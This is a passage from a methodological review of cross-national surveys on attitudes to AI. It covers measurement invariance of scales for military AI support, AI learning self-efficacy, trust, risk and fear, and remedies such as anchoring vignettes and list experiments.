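| UK | 4.61 | 22% | .91 | .88 | .78 |

The scale of support for military AI is reliable everywhere, though somewhat less so in China. Another index in the survey averages people's trust in the United States, China and Russia to behave responsibly. Its reliability varies widely, from an alpha of .78 in France, Italy and Spain to .30 in China. Chinese respondents gave their own country 6.17 out of 7 and the United States 3.22, so the average of their three ratings doesn't describe any one attitude.

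Most of the missing answers come from people who chose "cannot assess". They made up 6.6% of answers in China and 28.5% in France. The 12% of respondents who answered none of the six items were more often older, female and less educated. They also saw fewer benefits in AI and objected more to lethal autonomy, so they would probably have given lower ratings. If the missing answers averaged 4, the middle of the scale, China's lead over France would grow from about 0.4 points to about 0.6. An invariance test can't detect this problem because it uses only the answers people gave. For their main models, Jungherr and colleagues estimated the missing answers from each person's other answers.

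In those models, people who saw AI as riskier were slightly more supportive of its military use, although Jungherr and colleagues had expected them to oppose it. Holding other attitudes and demographics constant, support was 0.10 points higher for each extra point of perceived risk and 0.45 points higher for each extra point of perceived benefit. They suggest that people who find AI dangerous may want their own military to have it, or that a high risk rating may only mean that the respondent considers AI important.

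Another possibility is that some people tend to choose high numbers, which would raise their scores for both risk and support whatever they thought. This habit could also explain why confidence in the international order went with 0.10 more points of support, when the researchers had expected it to lower support. Answers from Taiwan show possible signs of the habit. Average agreement there was 5.31 with the view that Taiwan should do everything it can, including using military force, to prevent attacks by expansionist states, and 5.48 with the statement that the use of military force is never justified. But trust in major powers showed no positive link with support, so this habit is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

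Jungherr and colleagues report invariance tests only for support for military AI, not for the scales of perceived benefits and risks that they use to explain it. They find that the link between perceived risk and support is fairly consistent across countries, which assumes equal loadings on the risk scale as well. They also find that individual attitudes, most importantly optimism about AI, account for about half of the variation between countries. This assumes that average optimism is comparable across countries, which would require equal intercepts.

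### A narrow pass in 12 countries

The widest of the three tests concerns people's confidence that they can learn to use AI, which is different from liking or trusting it. In *Mapping AI learning readiness self-efficacy worldwide*, Oksanen, Osma and colleagues developed a five-item scale, the AILRSE-5, and gave it to adults in 12 countries on six continents in late 2024. Their invariance test across countries included 13,796 people. The test's degrees of freedom match those of a correctly specified model, so real differences in confidence didn't count as misfit.

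CFI was .989 in the configural model, .988 with equal loadings and .979 with equal intercepts. The last drop, of .009, is just within the limit, and Oksanen and colleagues conclude that the scale works equivalently across countries. But the configural model did not fit very well. Its RMSEA was .109, above the relaxed limit of .10 that they adopted, although they call the value acceptable. In separate analyses of each country, RMSEA reached .158 in Brazil and .163 in France.

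| Scale | Drop in CFI with equal loadings | Further drop with equal intercepts | Rise in RMSEA with equal intercepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIAS-4, 3 countries | .003 | .025 | .060 |
| Military AI, one factor, 9 countries | .002 | .015 | .011 |
| Military AI, two factors, 9 countries | .001 | .009 | .008 |
| AILRSE-5, 12 countries | .001 | .009 | .010 |

(The AIAS-4 figures for intercepts start from the model with item 4's loading free.)

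The AILRSE-5 and the two-factor military scale pass the test for equal intercepts under the limits Rutkowski and Svetina proposed, .010 on both indices, but every scale in the table fails under the stricter limit of .002 that Meade, Johnson and Braddy recommended. It would be more useful to know how much the unequal intercepts change the country averages. None of the three teams estimated this by letting some intercepts differ or by using factor alignment, as Yang and Ma did for trust in scientists.

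Average scores on the AILRSE-5, which runs from 5 to 35, ranged from 19.3 in Japan to 28.7 in Brazil. That gap is nearly two points per item on a seven-point scale, too large for unequal intercepts on one or two items to produce. Sampling may account for some of it, since Oksanen and colleagues note that their samples in Brazil and South Africa, the two countries with the highest scores, leaned towards people with more education and better access to digital technology.

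A bias that all five items share is harder to rule out. Every item begins with "I'm confident in my ability to", followed by a task such as learning to use new AI technologies to solve a problem. A national habit of agreeing would go unnoticed, and so would some translation problems. If the Japanese phrase for being confident in one's ability sounds more boastful than the Portuguese one, Japanese respondents would give lower answers to every item. The items are so similar, with correlations of .77 to .88, that whatever distorts one will probably distort the rest.

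A reversed item might have helped to detect a habit of agreeing with statements whatever they say. The first version of the AIAS had one, "I think AI technology is a threat to humans", but Grassini removed it because it correlated weakly with the other items. The remaining four formed a more consistent scale. Selecting items that correlate strongly with each other improves reliability, but it tends to remove the items that could reveal this habit.

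The middle of the AILRSE-5 ranking is much less secure than the extremes. Eight of the 12 countries have averages between 20.7 and 23.2. Oksanen and colleagues also gave the scale to other Finnish samples, some of adults in general and some of people in working life, and the Finnish averages ranged from 21.0 to 23.1. Finland ranks tenth in the main survey but would rank fifth with the highest of these averages. Requiring equal intercepts lowered CFI by .006 even across five Finnish samples that all answered in the same language. Some of the .009 drop between countries may therefore reflect differences in who took part.

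### Most validations stay inside one country

Tests like these are rare. *Contemporary AI attitude scale research* (Olpak, 2026) found 298 studies since 2022 in the Web of Science, a large index of academic journals, that developed or validated a scale related to AI. Attitudes to AI were the most common subject, with 51 studies. Only four of those sampled more than one country, while 16 sampled Türkiye alone.

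The search covered only English-language articles with "scale" or "instrument" in the title, so it missed some relevant work. The study of military AI has neither word in its title, and the AILRSE-5 measures something other than attitudes. But a study can collect data in several countries without testing invariance. Grassini explored the structure of the AIAS with British data and confirmed it with American data. Two years later, Talik and colleagues ran what they believe was the first test of whether the scale works the same way in different countries.

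Researchers usually translate a scale, give it to people in their own country and check that the items group together roughly as they did in the original study. Olpak counted six such adaptations of the AIAS-4 and seven of the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS), which has 20 items and separate scores for positive and negative attitudes. Olpak warns that adapting a scale to a new language doesn't establish that its scores are equivalent to the original ones.

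Yamaguchi, Hashimoto and Saito (2025), in *GAAIS-J*, surveyed 3,689 people in Japan using the Japanese version of the GAAIS. They removed the item "Organizations use AI unethically" because its loading was only .17. They suggest that the item failed because trust in institutions is higher in Japan, so answers to it reflect views of organisations more than views of AI. They describe the scale as supporting international comparisons, although they ran no multigroup test.

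That explanation looks weaker given the Spanish version. *Spanish Adaptation and Validation of the General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* (Arees, Guntín and colleagues, 2025) dropped four of the 20 items because of low loadings, including the one about unethical organisations. That item may be a poor measure of attitudes to AI in many places. The Japanese scale has 19 items and the Spanish one 16, so their total scores aren't comparable, whatever their loadings or intercepts. To compare the two countries, a researcher would have to use the 16 items that both versions kept.

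Arees and colleagues tested invariance, but only between men and women. Li, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring attitudes toward artificial intelligence*, tested a Chinese version of the ATTARI-12, another general attitude scale, on 920 undergraduates at one university. They found full scalar invariance between women and men and partial invariance between science and humanities students. These results are useful for comparing groups within Spain or within a Chinese university, but are almost no help in comparing Spain with China. If the Spanish translation of an item is too strongly worded, it will lower the answers of men and women alike, so comparing men with women will not reveal the problem.

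The ATTARI-12 is meant to give one general score, but in the Chinese study its items split into a positive factor and a negative one. This could mean that Chinese students think about the benefits and the dangers of AI separately. It could also mean only that the negatively worded items, which make up half the scale, work differently from the positive ones, as they often do in surveys. A validation in one country can't show whether the pattern is specific to that country. For that, researchers would need to analyse the Chinese answers together with answers from other countries.

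Such joint analyses don't always require a new survey. Talik and colleagues collected data only in Poland and reused Grassini's for the other two countries. Several other teams have already adapted the AIAS-4, so they could test it across more languages largely by sharing their data.

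## Do measures of trust in AI and perceived risk pass the test?

Two studies have tested scales of trust in AI across countries, and both scales include questions about perceived risk. One compared five countries and found that the scale worked alike in only some pairs. The other compared China and the United States and found equal loadings but only partly equal intercepts. Researchers have hardly tested measures of fear and worry, although many country rankings depend on them.

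### Facial recognition in five countries

*Assessing the Measurement Invariance of the Human–Computer Trust Scale* divides trust into four parts: whether a system is competent, whether it is benevolent (acts in the user's interest), how risky it is, and whether laws and technical safeguards protect the user. In 2023 and 2024, 586 people in Brazil, Singapore, Malaysia, Estonia and Mongolia watched a two-minute video about facial recognition systems in China and London. They rated 11 statements from the scale, plus three about their overall trust in such systems.

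The researchers removed two of the 11 statements before testing invariance because they worked badly. One was "I must be cautious when using" facial recognition systems, which was supposed to measure perceived risk. The researchers wanted each item's reliability, the share of its variance that the construct accounts for, to be at least .5. This item's reliability was .836 in Estonia, .313 in Malaysia and .000 in Mongolia, so Mongolians' answers to it were unrelated to their overall risk scores. The study doesn't establish why. The translation may have changed the meaning, or people may think caution is sensible with any technology, however safe.

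The other statement, that the systems have all the functionalities the respondent would expect from AI, was a weak measure of competence in Singapore and Estonia. Agreement depends partly on what people expect, so someone who expects very little of AI can agree without being impressed by it.

| | Brazil | Singapore | Malaysia | Estonia | Mongolia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 133 | 109 | 107 | 117 | 120 |
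| Aged 18 to 24 | 70% | 2% | 71% | 12% | 44% |
| Reliability: must be cautious | .61 | .64 | .31 | .84 | .00 |
| Reliability: risky to interact with | .82 | .78 | .36 | .81 | .57 |
| Reliability: has expected functionalities | .64 | .46 | .70 | .41 | .74 |
| Weight of benevolence in predicting trust | .39 | .13 | .40 | .16 | .35 |
| Weight of competence in predicting trust | .15 | .41 | .13 | .33 | .22 |
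| Correlation of perceived risk with trust | −.52 | −.40 | −.26 | −.58 | −.22 |

(The last three rows exclude the two statements that the researchers removed.)

The researchers then compared the countries two at a time with MICOM, the procedure for composite scores. Only three of the 10 pairs reached full compositional invariance: Singapore with Brazil, Singapore with Estonia, and Malaysia with Mongolia. Each pair involved five tests, so if the composites were the same everywhere, about eight pairs should have passed, allowing for false alarms. But none of the 10 failures among the 50 tests survives a strict correction for running so many. The scale probably works differently in some of these countries, but we can't be very confident which ones.

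The figure of three in 10 is also a poor summary of the scale. It was calculated after the two worst items had been removed, which makes the scale look better than it is. But half of the failures concern three extra statements about overall trust that aren't part of the scale, and six pairs would pass without them. Both failures on perceived risk involve Malaysia, where the item about whether interacting with the systems is risky remained a weak measure even after the repair.

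With only 107 to 133 people per country, the tests could easily miss moderate differences, so passing them is weak evidence that the scale works the same way in each country. The researchers recruited people partly through their own networks, and the samples differ greatly in age. Because MICOM doesn't test intercepts, the results don't support ranking countries by average trust, even within the three pairs that passed.

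The researchers acknowledge that they also departed from the MICOM procedure. Its last step, comparing means and variances, should follow only if compositional invariance holds, but they ran it for every pair of countries. No pair had equal means on all the constructs. This is a reason not to pool the countries' data as if they came from one population, but it doesn't show that the measurement differs between countries. If Estonians trust facial recognition more than Brazilians do, even a perfect scale will give unequal means.

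### Generative AI in China and the United States

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, developed a 22-item Human–AI Trust Scale for systems such as chatbots. They started with 72 items, most from existing scales of trust in technology or other people, and used answers from 1,546 people in China and the United States to choose the final 22. They then tested the scale on a new sample of 700 Chinese and 726 American respondents.

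The items formed four factors: competence, affective trust (for example, "AI is my close friend"), benevolence and integrity, and perceived risk. The model fitted well, with a CFI of .956 and an RMSEA of .055. Loadings were equal in the two countries but intercepts were not, so Sun and colleagues let the intercepts of the flagged items differ, which gave partial invariance. Their conclusion that the scale "demonstrated measurement invariance across cultural and gender groups" is therefore too strong for the comparison of countries.

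The article leaves the names and number of the flagged items to a supplement, so its readers can't judge whether the remaining items are sound enough to compare averages. If the flagged items all measure affective trust, for instance, the comparison of affective trust would use very few questions, while the other three comparisons could be fine.

The Chinese and American respondents also differ in ways that have little to do with nationality. Sun and colleagues recruited the Chinese through Credamo, a Chinese survey panel, and the Americans through Prolific. In the second sample, the Chinese were 10 years younger on average, and 68% were women, compared with 52% of the Americans. The gender difference probably matters least, because the scale worked similarly for women and men and their trust didn't differ significantly.

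Who joins the survey can matter more than which country they come from. Americans rated the importance of generative AI in their daily lives at 2.94 on average in the first sample and 4.87 in the second, while the Chinese average rose only from 5.58 to 5.77. The two American samples came from the same platform and were recruited within six months, yet they differed about twice as much as the Americans and the Chinese did in the second sample. Importance is strongly correlated with trust on this scale (.59), so a different American sample could give a noticeably different gap in trust between the two countries.

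### Does trust have the same parts everywhere?

Many trust scales draw on Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's 1995 model of trust between people. In this model, a person seems trustworthy because of their ability, benevolence and integrity. If people judge AI the same way, a trust scale should show three corresponding factors.

Americans don't seem to separate competence, benevolence and integrity. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, gave the 11-item Trust in AI Scale to 403 American adults. Benevolence and integrity correlated at .966, so they were almost impossible to tell apart. Liu and colleagues therefore combined them into one factor, "human-like trust", and kept competence as a second, "functionality trust", as the scale's developers had done.

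An experiment in the same study suggests that human-like trust and functionality trust are different. Before rating a chatbot, participants read that either an American or a Chinese company had developed it. They all then talked to the same model, GPT-4o. The Chinese label lowered human-like trust by about a quarter of a standard deviation and left functionality trust unchanged. This complicates international surveys that ask about "AI" in general, because people in China and the United States may have different companies' products in mind. That could affect their answers about benevolence even if both publics use the scale in the same way.

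Sun and colleagues also found a combined factor for benevolence and integrity, separate from competence, in their Chinese and American data, so the distinction between what a system can do and whether it means well has some support outside the United States. Support for the other parts is harder to judge because factor analysis can only find parts that the questionnaire asks about. Sun and colleagues found affective trust because they included items about warmth and friendship. The five-country scale has no such items, so its results can't show whether affective trust exists in Mongolia.

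Even where trust has the same parts, how much each part matters may differ between countries. In the five-country study, benevolence predicted overall trust better than competence did in Brazil, Malaysia and Mongolia, while competence was the better predictor in Singapore and Estonia. Seven of the 12 comparisons of these weights between the two groups of countries showed statistically significant differences, and none of the comparisons within the groups did. *Assessing the Measurement Invariance of the Human–Computer Trust Scale* tentatively suggests cultural explanations, such as greater individualism in Singapore and Estonia. Age would explain the pattern just as well, since the Brazilian, Malaysian and Mongolian samples had far more people under 25, and younger people may care more about benevolence.

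If the difference is real, a single trust score could mislead. Suppose people in two countries give facial recognition the same average score, in the first because they think it works and in the second because they think it serves their interests. News of a wrongful arrest caused by a technical error might reduce trust much more in the first country.

### Is perceived risk the opposite of trust?

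Some researchers reverse the scores on questions about risk or suspicion and average them with the scores on questions about trust. This makes sense only if low perceived risk and high trust are the same thing.

The most common questionnaire in research on trust in AI comes from Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000), who designed it for automated systems. It has seven items about trust and five about distrust. In their data, trust and distrust correlated at about −.95, so they treated the two as opposite ends of one dimension. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested this with 1,485 Americans, who each watched videos of a chatbot and a self-driving car, one working well and the other failing.

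A single factor fitted the answers badly, with a CFI of .887 and an RMSEA of .157. Separate factors for trust and distrust raised the CFI to .952, though the RMSEA of .103 was still well above the study's limit of .06. The study recommends reporting separate scores for trust and distrust. One argument for this is that low trust can have different causes. Someone who has never used a chatbot may neither trust nor distrust it, while a frequent user may trust it to write poems but distrust its scientific references.

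But all the trust items are worded positively and all the distrust items negatively, so the second factor could come from the wording alone, as it could for the Chinese ATTARI-12. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that theory supports distinguishing trust from distrust.

Their experiment doesn't settle whether trust and distrust are separate, because the two scores changed by almost the same amount in opposite directions, as they would if distrust were just the opposite of trust. When the chatbot failed, trust was 2.57 points lower and distrust 2.50 points higher than when it worked. For the car, the differences were 2.04 and 2.05. Stronger evidence that they are separate would be something that changes distrust but not trust, just as the Chinese label changed only one of human-like trust and functionality trust.

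Researchers sometimes use the same statements to measure distrust and perceived risk. Four of the five perceived-risk items in Sun and colleagues' study, including "The AI is deceptive", are distrust items from the questionnaire by Jian and colleagues. In Sun and colleagues' data, perceived risk was fairly strongly related to competence (.60, ignoring the sign) but only weakly to affective trust (.27). A small group, 3.7% of respondents, scored high on both trust and perceived risk. These people may have mixed feelings about AI, or they may just agree with every statement.

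The strength of the link also varies between samples. In the five-country study, people who saw more risk in facial recognition trusted it less in every country, but the correlation was −.58 in Estonia and −.22 in Mongolia. Unreliable items weaken correlations and could explain some of the difference, but correcting for the reliability of the remaining items still gives about −.71 and −.27. Perceived risk therefore predicts trust fairly well in the Estonian sample but poorly in the Mongolian one.

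Trust and risk are even less likely to be opposites when the questions concern different things. The items in both trust scales are mainly about using or interacting with a system. The risk questions in the Melbourne survey were about outcomes such as cyberattacks and job loss, which could affect people who never use AI. Someone can sensibly rely on a chatbot at work and still worry that their neighbours will lose their jobs to AI. This may partly explain why trust differed so much between emerging and advanced economies while concern about risks did not. It also means that a successful test of the risk items in a trust scale wouldn't validate survey questions about AI's risks to society.

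### Fear and worry remain almost untested

There appear to be no published tests of invariance across countries for scales of catastrophic risk from AI, and almost none for scales of fear, threat or anxiety. Rankings of countries by worry about AI therefore assume that scores are comparable across countries, which hardly anyone has checked.

The closest thing to a test covers only three items: I fear AI, AI will destroy humankind, and AI will cause many job losses. The scale's developers compared 461 people in Germany, 413 in China and 84 in the United Kingdom, most of them students. The loadings were equal across countries, but the intercepts were not. Even before either was constrained to be equal, the model fitted the Chinese answers poorly, and the item on job losses had a standardised loading of only .23 in China. The Chinese respondents reported less fear than the others, but these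 results give little reason to believe that they were actually less afraid.

Other fear scales have passed different tests. Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski (2020), in *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)*, tested their measure across three areas of application. *Developing and Validating the Chinese Version of the Attitudes Toward Large Language Models Scale* reports full invariance between frequent and infrequent users of language models, and describes the scales as applicable across cultures. Comparing these users can't support that claim, just as comparing men with women can't, because neither comparison tests for differences between cultures.

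The AI Anxiety Scale has versions in several languages and lengths. *Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German* reports an average score of 69.6 among 3,270 adults in Germany, on a possible range of 21 to 147. *Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Levels Among Healthcare Professionals*, a meta-analysis, included only studies that used this scale, partly to make their results comparable, but it accepted both the original 21-item version and a 16-item one. With seven-point answers, a total of 70 means an average of 3.3 per item on the long version and 4.4 on the short one. Researchers can easily correct for the number of items, but not for translations that measure anxiety differently.

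The largest rankings of fear use single questions. Morning Consult asks people in 19 markets every month whether AI is a major threat, a minor threat or no threat to their country. In *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, Dong, Conway and colleagues asked 10,000 people to rate from 0 to 100 how afraid they were of AI working as a doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker or journalist. Average fear was above 64 in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, and below 53 in Turkey, Japan and China.

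Dong and colleagues checked whether such differences could be due to chance. They built 20 artificial countries by drawing answers at random from the whole sample, then compared how much these varied with how much the real countries did. Depending on the occupation, the variance was 1.0 to 4.2 between the artificial countries and 13.2 to 37.1 between the real ones. This rules out chance, but a national habit of choosing high numbers would also make real countries differ more than artificial ones. Dong and colleagues mention that other researchers could convert the ratings to ranks to study differences in how people use the scale, but they report no invariance test.

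Their explanation of fear is somewhat less vulnerable to this problem. For each occupation, they counted how many of eight traits, such as fairness or warmth, the respondent thought AI could display to at least the degree the job requires. Each additional match went with about one point less fear. The same person rated both what the job requires and what AI could display, on the same scale, so a habit of choosing high numbers should largely cancel out of the count, though not out of the country averages.

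Large tests of fear scales are feasible. *The Fear of COVID-19 Scale*, by Sawicki, Żemojtel-Piotrowska and colleagues, examined measurement invariance across 48 countries, more than the Melbourne survey of AI covered. For AI, the six occupation ratings would be a good place to start. Dong and colleagues have published their data, so researchers could check whether the ratings form a single fear factor and whether its loadings and intercepts are equal in the 20 countries.

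## Why might people in different countries answer the same AI question differently, and what can be done about it?

Japanese people appear more familiar with AI than Indians in one recent survey and less familiar in another. For the Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025) asked how much people had heard or read about AI, and 53% of Japanese adults said a lot, compared with 14% of Indians. In a survey for Google, Ipsos (2026) asked how much people felt they knew about AI tools, and 39% of Indians said a lot, compared with 4% of the Japanese. Japan and India are extreme cases, but across the 17 countries in both surveys, the shares answering "a lot" to the two questions have a correlation of about −.65.

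People can hear about AI without knowing much about it, but it would be strange if the publics that had heard the most really knew the least. Something else about the questions, answers or samples must differ between countries. An invariance test can show that a scale has this kind of problem but not what causes it, and different causes need different remedies.

### Words that change meaning in translation

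A translation can be correct by the dictionary and still change the question people think they are answering. "Risk" is the best-documented example. Before the first World Risk Poll, a survey of more than 140 countries, the polling company Gallup tested draft questions in eight countries through 90 cognitive interviews, in which people explain what they took each question to mean and how they chose an answer. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Talking Risk* (2019) reports that the word for "risk" had more than one meaning in some languages. Most people associated it with danger, but a sizeable minority talked about money and tended to see a risk as a bet that could ruin or enrich them.

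Lloyd's Register Foundation (2019) found that the word "risk" made 60% of people polled think more of danger and 21% more of opportunity. People with more education and people in high-income economies were more likely to think of opportunity. The word is also ambiguous within countries. In the University of Basel's *How Society Thinks About Risk*, a national sample of 1,205 people gave word associations for "risk", and threat was the most prominent theme, closely followed by fortune. If people in richer countries more often take "risk" to mean opportunity, asking how risky AI is could make them look more worried than they are.

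Gallup tried to solve this by reading everyone a definition of risk as something that may cause harm or loss, but which "could also result in a reward or something good", so the definition kept both meanings. Avoiding the word "risk" seems safer. The Melbourne survey's question about concern, for instance, uses the phrase "potential negative outcomes".

"Trust" may be just as hard to translate. Yamaguchi and colleagues cite research suggesting that Japanese people emphasize trust within established relationships more than trust in people generally. Someone who thinks of trust this way could hesitate to say they trust AI even if they expect it to work well.

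Most AI surveys check their wording by back-translation, which can miss differences in strength. *Developing and Validating the Arabic Version of the Attitudes Toward Large Language Models Scale* (Barajeeh, Yankouskaya and colleagues, 2025) used this method. Its Arabic version of "I fear them" literally means "I feel fear of them". A competent translator could turn this back into "I fear them" without showing whether the Arabic statement is easier or harder to agree with.

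In team translation, several translators work independently and then settle their differences with people who know the subject and survey design. Even when the team agrees on a good translation, the question can still work badly in the new country. Yamaguchi and colleagues used part of this method, combining two independent translations before the back-translation, but they later had to drop the item about unethical organisations.

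Cognitive interviews catch problems that translators don't notice. In Gallup's interviews, many people with little education thought a "self-driving vehicle" was one they drive themselves. Some religious respondents were reluctant to estimate the chance of future harm, so they might also be reluctant to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. Many people also didn't understand how to express likelihood on a scale from 0 to 100, the same range that Dong and colleagues used for fear. But Gallup interviewed only about ten people per language, which is enough to discover a serious misunderstanding but far too few to detect wording that shifts the average answer by half a point.

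### Different pictures of AI

People may think of different things when asked about "artificial intelligence", even if the term is translated perfectly. When *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) asked people in eight countries to describe AI, many mentioned computers or robots that think, learn or do human tasks. Others described the internet or something that wasn't technology, and one person could think only of chess programs. People's ideas of AI still vary now that chatbots exist. *From tools to thieves* (2025) collected metaphors for AI including a robot that fills orders at Amazon and a relative who thinks they know everything.

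Many surveys define AI for respondents, but their definitions differ. Pew told respondents that AI is designed to learn human tasks, such as recognising speech or pictures. The World Risk Poll asked about "machines or robots that can think and make decisions". A person could reasonably welcome speech recognition and fear robots that make decisions.

An experiment on workplace decisions suggests that the use people have in mind affects their trust more than the system's name does. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021) varied what participants were told a system was called and what it did. Compared with another label, "algorithm" raised trust by about 0.6 points in one scenario and lowered it by about 0.2 points when the system assigned work. The task made a larger difference. Under the comparison label, trust was 2.4 points higher for assigning work than in the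 other scenario, about four times the larger effect of the word. If most Koreans think of a translation app and most Britons think of software that rejects job applications, their countries could differ greatly in "trust in AI" even if both publics would give each system the same rating.

One remedy is to name the system, as the Melbourne team did with its four uses of AI. The questionnaire that Barajeeh and colleagues translated goes further, with separate scales for large language models in general and for the one a person uses most. Even then, respondents aren't all judging the same thing. The model an Arabic speaker uses most might be ChatGPT or a regional one such as Jais or Fanar, and people who use none can't answer the questions about their most-used model. Similarly, "facial recognition" may suggest unlocking a phone in one country and police cameras in another. Researchers can also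 specify who runs the system and why, but the more they specify, the less they learn about attitudes to AI in general.

### Habits of answering

People also differ in how readily they agree with statements and how often they choose the ends of a scale. In a survey about AI in 17 countries, Ipsos (2024) found that 78% of both Americans and Indians agreed with one statement, but 47% of Indians agreed strongly, compared with 33% of Americans. The two countries are level if a researcher counts everyone who agrees, but India is 0.17 points ahead if the researcher scores the four answers from 1 to 4 and averages them. Indians may feel more strongly about the statement or may just be more willing to say "strongly", and we can't tell which from answers to one statement.

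These habits are easy to misdiagnose. Japanese respondents were more negative than others about the same statement, but no more moderate than the Belgians or the French. Only 5% agreed strongly, the lowest share in the survey, while 19% disagreed strongly, the highest share. Together, 24% chose one of the two extremes, the same share as in Belgium and France. Someone who looked only at the 5% might conclude that the Japanese respondents were avoiding extreme answers, as Japanese people are commonly thought to do.

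A scale with equal numbers of positive and negative statements corrects for a habit of agreeing, because the habit's effects cancel when the researcher reverses the scores on the negative statements and averages all the scores. This balance doesn't correct for a habit of choosing extreme answers. A mildly favourable person with that habit would give the positive statements a 7 and the negative ones a 1, and would appear strongly favourable. Negative statements may also form a separate factor, as they did in the Chinese version of the ATTARI-12.

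Researchers can instead estimate each person's habits statistically and remove their effect. They might measure how often someone agrees with unrelated statements, or with pairs of statements that seem to contradict each other. The danger is that this also removes real opinions. Poushter and colleagues offered people the option of being equally concerned and excited about AI, and 61% of South Koreans chose it, compared with 35% of people in Turkey. Someone with such mixed feelings would honestly agree that AI excites them and that it concerns them. A model that treats this as a habit of agreeing would correct South Korean scores the most, and would be wrong to do so. (Some people may have picked "equally" because it was the easy middle answer, so the true share with mixed feelings could be lower.)

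A cruder method is to subtract each person's average answer from all their answers. If most of the questions are favourable to AI, that average mostly reflects the attitude the survey is trying to measure, so subtracting it removes much of that attitude from the data.

### Comparing oneself with the neighbours

People who rate their own knowledge of AI need some standard for "a lot", and they may take it from the people around them. An Indian who uses a chatbot every day may know more about AI than most of their neighbours and so answer "a lot", while a Japanese person with the same skills may compare themselves with engineers and answer "a little". This could explain part of the strange result for self-rated knowledge.

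Health surveys have long had this problem. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) quotes the economist Amartya Sen on two Indian states. People in Kerala live longest but report the most illness, while people in Bihar have short lives and poor medical facilities but report the least.

King and colleagues address this problem with the anchoring vignette, a short description of a fixed case that every respondent rates on the same scale they use to rate themselves. Because the case is the same for everyone, differences in its ratings should reveal differences in how people use the scale.

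In an invented example, two people rate how willing they are to rely on AI, from 1 to 7, and then rate three fictional characters.

| | Person in country A | Person in country B |
|---|---|---|
| Own willingness | 5 | 4 |
| Maya asks a chatbot for recipes but never for anything important | 3 | 1 |
| Leo lets it write his work emails and checks each one | 6 | 3 |
| Ines lets it manage her savings and doesn't check | 7 | 6 |
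| Position among the characters | Between Maya and Leo | Between Leo and Ines |
| Corrected score | 3 | 5 |

The person in country A rates themselves as less willing than Leo to rely on AI, and the person in country B rates themselves as more willing than Leo, even though the raw answers suggest that the person in country A is the more willing of the two. The corrected score records these positions: 1 is below Maya, 2 is level with Maya, 3 is between Maya and Leo, and so on up to 7, which is above Ines. With J vignettes, there are 2J + 1 positions.

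In practice, people sometimes give two characters the same rating or put them in an unexpected order. *Using Anchoring Vignettes to Adjust Self-Reported Personality* sets out rules for scoring such answers. For example, if someone rates Leo, Ines and themselves all at 6, their corrected score could be 4, 5 or 6.

The correction can reverse a ranking. King and colleagues asked 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 in three Mexican ones how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexicans, but had less after the correction. Forty percent of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below that of a character who can't vote, thinks nobody in the government cares and suffers in silence. King and colleagues had no independent measure to check the result against, but the corrected ranking is much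 more plausible than the raw one, since Mexicans had recently voted their ruling party out of office.

Vignettes make a survey longer, so King and colleagues also developed a statistical model that lets researchers ask only some of the respondents to rate them. The model estimates how the boundaries between answers depend on characteristics such as age or country.

Both versions need two assumptions. Response consistency means people use the scale the same way for themselves as for the characters. It would fail if someone thought that checking every email showed high willingness in Leo but only moderate willingness in themselves. Vignette equivalence means everyone sees each character as having the same level of the attitude, apart from random error. It would fail if people in one country assumed Ines's bank would refund any losses, while people in another assumed she could lose everything.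 The two groups would then be rating different levels of willingness to rely on AI.

No published studies appear to have tested these assumptions for AI questions, and the results from health surveys are discouraging. *Promises and pitfalls of anchoring vignettes in health survey research* examined widely used vignettes with data from 52,388 people in 10 countries. Response consistency held fairly well, but vignette equivalence failed substantially, both between countries and between socioeconomic groups. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* compared answers with objective measures of mobility and cognition in eight African and Asian countries. Both assumptions failed between countries, although vignette equivalence held within some of them.

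*Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes* (Hu, Lee and colleagues, 2022) proposes using pictures instead of text. This makes sense for health, because a drawing can show how well someone walks, but it would be harder to draw how much someone trusts a chatbot.

Even when both assumptions hold, vignettes correct only for differences in how people use the answer options. King and colleagues state that people must also understand the question in the same way. If "rely on" means something different in two languages, having people compare themselves with Leo won't correct for that difference.

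### Answers people would rather not give

People may hide their opinion of AI if criticising the government or a powerful company could get them into trouble. This would inflate reported trust most in the countries where criticism is most dangerous. In the 2019 World Risk Poll, 47% of people in North America expected AI to mostly harm their country, compared with 11% in East Asia, according to The Next Web's *Study reveals big regional divides in views on AI risks*. Some respondents in China may have answered "mostly help" out of caution, though the question didn't mention the government or any company. The poll data can't show how many did.

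When Gallup designed the World Risk Poll, it looked for questions that could cause problems in countries that censor surveys, including questions about trust in the government and the police. Questions about whether people trust their government to regulate AI are obvious ones to check in the same way.

Poushter and colleagues report that 89% of Indians trust their own country to regulate AI effectively, the highest share of the 25 countries. Pew interviewed Indians face to face, which might encourage polite or patriotic answers. But the average across the ten countries with face-to-face interviews was 58%, only slightly above the 52% in the 13 countries with telephone interviews, so the interview method probably doesn't explain India's score. Indians were also more willing to answer about their own country than about others, with 6% unsure or refusing, compared with 19% for the United States.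 This is weak evidence that they answered candidly, because someone afraid of the authorities would be safer expressing trust than refusing to answer.

A list experiment lets people answer a sensitive question without revealing their own view. Researchers show half the respondents four harmless statements and ask how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I worry about how the government uses AI to watch people". If the averages are 2.0 and 2.4, about 40% of people agree with the sensitive statement.

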